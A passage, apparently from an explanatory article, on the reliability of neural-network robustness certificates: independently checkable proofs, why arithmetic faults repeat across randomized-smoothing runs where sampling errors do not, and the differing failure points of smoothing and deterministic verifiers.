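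A stronger safeguard is to have the verifier write out its proof for a separate program to check. Checking a proof is easier than searching for one. For example, the robustness proof for the earlier two-unit network at (0.24, 0) has two cases, each with a linear bound, and a checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole ball and that both bounds are positive. It can do this in exact fractions, where the smaller bound is 1/2 − 12/25 = 1/50. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier, although a proof with millions of cases would still take a long time to check.

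Some verifiers produce checkable proofs, but Zhou and colleagues note that each proof format is tied to one verifier and can't be used to test most others. As of November 2026, VNN-COMP still doesn't require checkable proofs. Even if a proof about the network in exact arithmetic is checked and correct, its conclusion can still be false for the program that runs the network with rounding.

### Errors that repeat

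A sampling error comes from the noise drawn in one run, so a second run with new noise will probably not repeat it, and a smaller α makes it rarer. An arithmetic fault is part of the procedure, so it recurs in every run and can affect every input for the same reason. This is how all 1,000 smoothing certificates could be false at α = 0.001, and how MIPVerify could issue false proofs for 95.6% of a test set. The union bound and Theorem 6 can't correct for this because both assume that each run fails with probability at most α.

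A deterministic certificate can still be false, even though it has no α. The chance of this depends on the verifier's code and on how closely the deployed arithmetic matches the verifier's model, and nobody has measured either as a probability.

Smoothing and deterministic verification can fail in different places. Smoothing doesn't need to model the network's arithmetic, because any rounding inside the network is part of f. But f must behave the same way throughout. Voráček and Hein give the example of an f that returns one class for its first million queries and another afterwards, which would make the certificates worthless. Moving the network to different hardware also changes f slightly, but this matters only for noisy copies near a decision boundary. Smoothing needs only a short piece of code to be correct, the part that generates the noise, adds it, counts the votes and computes the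 radius. A deterministic verifier must model every operation in the network correctly, and its search or optimiser must also be correct.

Levine and Feizi's exact splitting noise avoids most of these problems. It needs no random draws and computes its radius from whole-number vote counts. Unless a threshold falls between the original and altered values, f receives bit-for-bit identical inputs, so rounding cannot reveal which value was used.
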